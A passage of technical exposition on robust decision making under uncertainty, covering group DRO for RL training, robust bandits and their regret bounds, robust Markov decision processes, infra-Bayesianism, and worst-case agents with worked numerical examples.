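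Panaganti and colleagues sort the problems into groups by how often at least one of eight recent attempts succeeded, and update the groups as the model improves. Their first method, Prompt-GDRO, gives more weight to groups with a high average loss, regardless of how common they are. It uses a softened worst case much like the one in ALSO.

The second method, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many answers the model writes to each problem, without changing those weights. For a fixed total number of answers, the learning signal is least noisy when the number per problem in each group is proportional to the square root of that group's variance. If two equally common groups have variances of 1 and 9, writing two answers to each problem in the first and six in the second gives the signal an average variance of 1.0, compared with 1.25 for four answers each.

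The test used three sizes of the Qwen3-Base model and measured how often at least one of eight answers was correct. The gains are relative to GRPO's score.

| Model size | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | +9.74% | +10.64% |
| 4 billion parameters | +13.13% | +10.59% |
| 8 billion parameters | +8.96% | +9.20% |

These gains are in average performance, so they show that group DRO can direct training effort well, but not that it guarantees a minimum level of performance. The loss that sets the weights also differs from the failure rate. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, none scores above the average, and the problem contributes no reward signal. In practice, the weight moved towards problems at the edge of what the model could solve. The groups also depend on the model's current ability and change as it learns, so doing well in each of them does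 not guarantee good performance under a fixed shift, such as from algebra to geometry.

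## An agent that learns by acting

In most of the cases so far, the decision maker's choices did not affect what data arrived. The seller who ordered 10 units was an exception, because selling out hid how many more units customers wanted. An agent that acts repeatedly always has this problem. It observes only the result of the option it chose, so its choices determine what it can learn.

The standard model is the *bandit problem*. In each round, the agent plays one of several slot machines, or *arms*, and receives a payoff. In the *stochastic* version, each machine has a fixed but unknown payoff distribution. In the *adversarial* version, the payoffs can follow any pattern. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a problem between the two, which later papers call the *robust bandit*. Here a *hypothesis* assigns each machine a set of distributions. One hypothesis is true, but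 the agent doesn't know which. Each outcome comes from some distribution in the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the chosen machine, and that distribution can change every round, even in response to the agent's earlier choices.

As with the changing urns, the agent can learn which sets apply but not what will happen within them.

### Two machines

Suppose machines A and B each pay 1 or 0, and the agent considers two hypotheses about their chances of paying.

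| Hypothesis | Machine A | Machine B | Best guaranteed expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak A | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4, from B |
| Strong A | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.5, from A |

An agent that applied MEU to everything it considered possible would play B in every round, because A's chance might be as low as 0.3. If "strong A" is true and B's payoff is as low as it can be, this agent loses at least 0.1 per round and never finds out, because it never plays A.

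Kosoy's agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst case within each one. It picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed payoff among those it has not ruled out, then plays the machine that provides that payoff. Here it starts with A and continues until the results are too poor for "strong A". Suppose it gives up on A when its total payoff after n rounds falls below 0.5n − 2√n. If "strong A" is true, the chance that it gives up within 1,000 rounds is less than 1 per cent.

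If "weak A" is true and A always pays with probability 0.3, the agent gives up on A after about 100 rounds, because 0.3n = 0.5n − 2√n when n = 100. Machine B would have guaranteed 0.4 per round, so the agent earns about 10 less in total than if it had played B from the start.

No other pattern of payoffs from A can leave the agent noticeably further behind. As long as the agent stays with A, it has collected at least 0.5n − 2√n, so its total falls short of the guaranteed 0.4n by at most 2√n − 0.1n, which never exceeds 10. If A's payoffs are just high enough to keep the agent playing, they average more than 0.4 in the long run, so the agent doesn't need to learn which hypothesis is true and may never do so.

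### Regret against the guaranteed payoff

Let H(x) be the true set of distributions for machine x, and r the payoff. The best worst-case value is

V* = max over x of min over p in H(x) of E_p[r].

Kosoy defines *regret* after N rounds as N × V* minus the lowest expected total payoff the agent could receive while the machines stay within their true sets. Regret therefore compares the agent with one that knows the true sets but not how the machines will behave within them.

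The usual benchmark for adversarial bandits is the best single machine in hindsight, which can be much more demanding. Suppose "weak A" is true, A always pays with probability 0.6, and B would have paid with probability 0.8. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent in the example stays with A and earns about 600, compared with the guaranteed 400 and the about 800 that B would have earned.

With only two machines, the agent could aim for the harder benchmark, the best machine in hindsight. Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, comes within order √N of that machine's total, which is at least N × V* in expectation. But the bound also grows with the square root of the number of machines, so it gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many. For agents that take several steps in a row, Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a family of problems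 in which regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Under the weaker benchmark, the agent can still benefit from a favorable environment, provided that some hypothesis describes what makes it favorable. If A always pays with probability at least 0.5, both hypotheses in the table are true. An agent with low regret under every hypothesis must then earn about 0.5 per round, the higher of the two guaranteed values.

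### Bounds for infinitely many arms

Kosoy's main result concerns problems with infinitely many arms. In one example, about setting a town's traffic lights, each arm is a choice of lengths for the red and green phases at two junctions. The residents of one district make a fixed average number of leisure trips, some to the beach and some to the cinema. The split changes unpredictably with the weather, the films and even the light settings.

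The agent can learn the total from past traffic, but it has to assume the worst about the split. Total waiting time is linear in the number of trips, so the worst split sends everyone down the road with the longer average wait. The best setting makes the two waits equal, because a longer red phase on the faster road doesn't increase the worst-case waiting time and helps the crossing traffic.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

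- A hypothesis restricts only the mean of the outcome, and allows every distribution with a permitted mean.
- The restrictions are linear equations, such as "beach trips and cinema trips add up to 0.8 on average", and not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance.
- The equations depend linearly on an unknown parameter vector with D_Z dimensions. For every arm, they consist of D_W independent equations that at least one possible outcome satisfies.

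Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a *confidence set* of parameter vectors that fit the data. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays the corresponding arm until the average outcome allows a substantial cut to the confidence set. Each cut removes at least a fixed fraction of the set's volume, so only a limited number of cuts can be expensive. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

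(R/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N + D_Z² × C.

Average regret per round therefore falls like 1/√N. C is the range of the rewards, and R measures how unevenly the equations respond to the parameters. S measures the angle at which the permitted means meet the boundary of the possible outcomes. If they barely touch the boundary, a tiny error in the equations can move the permitted means a long way.

Regret grows only like ln N if there is a suitable gap between the hypotheses. Whenever an overoptimistic hypothesis leads the agent to an inferior arm, the means it permits for that arm must be at least a distance g from the true ones.

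Kosoy also proves lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm. Regret must increase as S shrinks or R grows, and any bound in terms of these quantities must be at least of order D_Z√N. The example behind the result for S also explains why the theorem excludes inequalities. As S approaches zero, the equations in the example turn into inequalities, and regret must grow at least like N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the arms. With D = 21, this is N^0.9, so the agent learns very slowly. The ranges in the two-machine example are also inequalities, but they cause no such problem there.

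### A more general theory

Appel and Kosoy allow any class of hypotheses that assign a convex set of distributions to each act. They examine whether every choice either brings a good reward or provides useful information.

At each step, the agent has an estimate of how the environment behaves. A hypothesis remains a serious candidate if this estimate fits almost entirely inside its sets, even if the sets also allow very different behavior. For example, an estimate that A pays with probability 0.6 is no evidence against "weak A", which allows any probability from 0.3 to 0.7. The *decision-estimation coefficient* is, roughly, the most that the agent's best randomized choice can fall short of a candidate's guaranteed value when the estimate is within distance ε of that candidate's sets.

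If d(ε) is the largest value of this coefficient over all estimates, then regret over T rounds is at most

2T × d(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

β bounds the total error of the estimates, α bounds how much they overestimate the rewards in total, and δ is the probability that either bound fails. If d(ε) is proportional to ε, the first term is proportional to √(βT).

The bound needs α as well as β because an estimate can fit a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, the arm always gives 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction never conflicts with the hypothesis, but the reward falls 0.1 short of it every time.

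Appel and Kosoy's estimator limits both errors by imitating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions lie far outside that hypothesis's sets. A pessimistic bettor profits if the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can hold more than this total, so neither error can continue indefinitely. With finitely many outcomes and hypotheses, β is at most ln(2K/δ), where K is the number of hypotheses.

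For Kosoy's linear problems with finitely many arms and outcomes, this approach reduces the dependence on the number of parameters from D_Z² to D_Z. Appel and Kosoy's corresponding lower bound is looser. Given suitable estimates, it determines which problems allow regret to grow like a power of T with an exponent below 1, but not the exact exponent. Appel and Kosoy don't address how long the calculations take.

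### Which cases a computer can solve

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, published in October, give the first algorithm for these linear problems that provably runs in polynomial time. Its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The arms and the outcomes must each form a ball, and the reward must be linear. A hypothesis restricts the mean outcome y for arm x by equations of the form

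Cy + Bx + d = 0,

where the agent doesn't know C, B or d. As before, the permitted means must not barely touch the boundary of the outcomes.

The algorithm keeps a record of average outcomes from earlier blocks of rounds. From this record it calculates a number p(x, y), which is small if outcome y from arm x would resemble earlier results and large if it would be surprising. It then plays the arm with the highest score,

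min over y of [r(x, y) + λp(x, y)], with λ ≈ √T.

After n rounds with the same arm, the agent compares n × p(x, ȳ) with 1, where ȳ is the average outcome in the block. Once the product reaches 1, the agent adds the average to its record and starts a new block. For an arm with a high score, a poor reward requires a surprising outcome, and surprising outcomes soon end the block. There are only about log T blocks. The agent loses at most about λ per block, plus about 1/λ per round, so the total loss is of order √T. An earlier version with fixed-length blocks achieved only T^(2/3). The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement.

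To choose the arm, the agent must maximize a minimum, which is often hard. Here, convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, leaving one maximization with six quadratic constraints. A known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time.

Small changes make the problem *NP-hard*, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of problems for which none is known.

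| Change to the problem | Result |
|---|---|
| The outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball | NP-hard |
| The arms form a simplex | Polynomial time, by running Exp3 on the corners |
| The arms form a general polytope | NP-hard |
| The equations multiply the arm, the outcome and the parameters together | NP-hard |

The first row matters most in practice, because the distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. In all three hard cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy for such an agent, but learning is hard.

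### When actions change the situation

In a *Markov decision process*, unlike a bandit problem, the agent's action affects the next state, whose distribution depends only on the current state and action. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces each of these distributions with a set P(s, a), and any distribution in the set may apply whenever the agent takes action a in state s. Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed the theory in articles published in 2005.

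If future rewards count less by a factor γ per step, the best worst-case value of each state satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*,

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′)V(s′)].

Suppose a machine can run fast, earning 2 per step, or slowly, earning 1. At each step, it breaks down with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 if it runs fast and 0.05 if it runs slowly. A broken machine earns nothing from then on, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

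| Policy | Breakdown probability | Value of a working machine |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.3 | 2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 5.41 |
| Always fast | 0.2 | 2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 7.14 |
| Always slow | 0.05 | 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.90 |

An agent following the worst-case rule runs the machine slowly, whereas one that put the probability of a breakdown at 0.2 would run it fast. A computer can solve the equation by starting from any values and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

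The equation works one step at a time because the transition probabilities can vary independently for each state and action, which makes the set of priors rectangular. If the probabilities in several states depended on the same fixed but unknown number, the resulting policy could be too cautious, as with the two coins.

An agent that doesn't know the sets has to learn them. According to Appel and Kosoy, most earlier research assumed that each set is a ball and that the agent trains on the distributions at the centres, as when a simulator trains a robot for the real world. Their agent learns from the environment itself over T episodes of H steps each. With S states and A actions, its regret is at most of order

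H√(S³AT),

again up to logarithmic factors. They assume that, under at least one permitted behaviour of the environment, the expected reward still to come in an episode never exceeds 1. The best earlier bound, on the same reward scale, was H(SAT²)^(1/3). The new one is lower only when T is greater than S⁷A, if we ignore constants and logarithms. With ten states and four actions, that takes 40 million episodes. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can also achieve regret of order √T without observing the environment's choices.

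### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing a general theory of such agents, called *infra-Bayesianism*, in 2020. The theory assumes that the world is too complex for an agent to model completely, partly because it contains the agent itself and other agents just as complicated. A Bayesian whose models are all incomplete may become confident in a wrong one, as with the five-ball urn. An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses are each a set of distributions, so a hypothesis can describe some features of the world correctly and leave the others open.

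In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The odd-numbered bits may follow a pattern that no computer could calculate. Any single distribution has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too, and those may be badly wrong. The set of all distributions under which the even bits are 0 places no constraint on the odd ones. If this hypothesis is true, the agent can learn it and use it.

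The agent holds an ordinary prior over its hypotheses. If w_i is the weight of hypothesis i and C_i its set, an act's value is

V(f) = Σ_i w_i × min over p in C_i of E_p[u(f)].

This is still MEU. The set of priors consists of every distribution you get by picking one member from each C_i and averaging them with the weights w_i.

In the two-machine example, if "strong A" has weight w, one play of A is worth 0.3(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.3 + 0.2w, compared with 0.4 for B. With one round left, the agent plays A if w is above 1/2. With many rounds left, it has another reason to try A, because the result may be useful later.

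A partial hypothesis still has to be true. If any even-numbered bit can be 1, the guarantee based on the first hypothesis no longer holds. Infra-Bayesianism therefore weakens the assumption that the truth is among the models, but doesn't remove it.

### What the affine term adds

Updating every distribution in a set can make an agent abandon its plans. In the two-coin problem, the bettor planned to bet that the fair coin X would land heads, whatever the signal, but took the sure 0.4 once the signal arrived.

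Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by replacing each distribution with an *affine measure*, which consists of a distribution p, a scale factor λ and a constant b. It gives an act the value

λE_p[u(f)] + b.

When the agent makes an observation, it keeps only the part of the distribution consistent with that observation. It then adds to b the utility its plan would have contributed in the cases just ruled out. In the interview, Kosoy describes the constant b as a record of expected utility in those other cases, and the factor as a record of how probable the current case was.

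The two coins matched with probability 1/2. In the other case, the plan was to bet on heads, which contributes b = ½(1 − q), where q is again coin Y's unknown chance of landing heads.

| Choice after a match | Value for a given q | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | ½q + ½(1 − q) | 0.5 |
| Take the sure 0.4 | 0.2 + ½(1 − q) | 0.2 |

The bettor now keeps to the plan and doesn't have to pretend that coin X may be biased, as a rectangular set requires. The earlier objection to letting ruled-out cases affect a choice still applies. The result of updating also depends on the agent's utilities and plan, so it doesn't describe only the world.

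### Experiments with simple agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) describes the first working agents of this kind. It covers problems with finitely many outcomes in which the agent's actions don't change the situation.

The main test has two machines, one that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and one that pays 1 with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the machine that pays more often also occasionally costs 1,000, while in a safe world it never does. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which machine pays more often, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The baselines are two Bayesian agents that also have a prior probability for a risky world. The *greedy* one always plays the machine with the higher expected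 reward, and the other uses *Thompson sampling*, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. Regret is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
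| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent clearly beats Bayesian agents that are almost certain the world is safe when it is almost certainly risky, but it only ties with a greedy Bayesian that has the right prior. That prior doesn't have to be very accurate. The scores imply that each play of a trapped machine loses 9.6 on average, while avoiding a safe one loses 0.4. A greedy Bayesian therefore avoids the better machine whenever 9.6a is more than 0.4(1 − a), where a is its probability for a risky world. This holds for any a above 0.04,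 so even a prior of 10 per cent would have led to the cautious choice.

When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent does about as badly as possible. Its median regret of 39.6 corresponds to playing the worse machine in 99 of 100 rounds.

Another test, which requires no learning, uses two machines whose payout probabilities can change every round. The first machine's probability stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second, which guarantees a payout probability of at least 0.4. Its payout probability can fall short of the better machine's by up to 0.3 per round, compared with up to 0.5 for an agent that always plays the first. The Bayesian baselines are each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine.

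They also tried *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor guesses the agent's choice in advance. One box always contains 1, and a closed box contains 10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. With a predictor of accuracy a, taking only the closed box earns 10a on average and taking both earns 11 − 10a, so taking only the closed box is better if a is above 0.55. The infra-Bayesian agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. But it knew the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depended on its own policy, so it didn't need a set of distributions. Any agent that compared whole policies using this information would have made the same choices.

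Aryal and colleagues list the restriction to small hypothesis sets as one limitation of their work, and note that their agents' regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Does caution lead to paralysis?

Critics worry that worst-case agents will never try anything new, because a new action could always turn out badly. This happened in the trap experiment, where the agent learned which machine was better and then avoided it, even when 99 per cent of worlds were safe.

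The usual reply is that an agent should assume the worst only about what it cannot learn. Whether a machine is a trap stays fixed during a run, so a designer can make "safe" and "risky" separate hypotheses and let the agent find out which is true. In the two-machine example, separating them led the agent to try A instead of playing B forever.

Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on how long the agent will play. The scores in the trap test are consistent with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each play. At that rate, an agent that tries the better machine in a risky world has its first catastrophe after 100 plays on average, and has lost about 960 by then. In a safe world, it can gain at most 40 over 100 rounds, but over 100,000 rounds it can gain 40,000, which is large compared with the possible loss. The regret bounds describe long-run performance, so they don't give an agent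 with few rounds left a reason to explore.

The reply also assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose one of two doors leads to a payoff of 1 in every later round, the other leads to 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whatever method it uses to choose, it picks the wrong door with probability at least 1/2 under one of the two hypotheses, so its expected regret under that hypothesis grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The bounds for bandits and episodes avoid this because each round or episode starts afresh.

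In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent that handles dangerous exploration differently. It has a Bayesian posterior over complete models of the world, takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches a chosen level, and maximizes the lowest expected reward over this set. Because this agent would explore too little on its own, it can defer to a mentor, such as a human expert. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor while deferring less and less often. With enough pessimism, it is also unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before. Their proofs assume that the true environment is one of the agent's models. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only a true partial description, but without a mentor it has no comparable protection against a first irreversible mistake.
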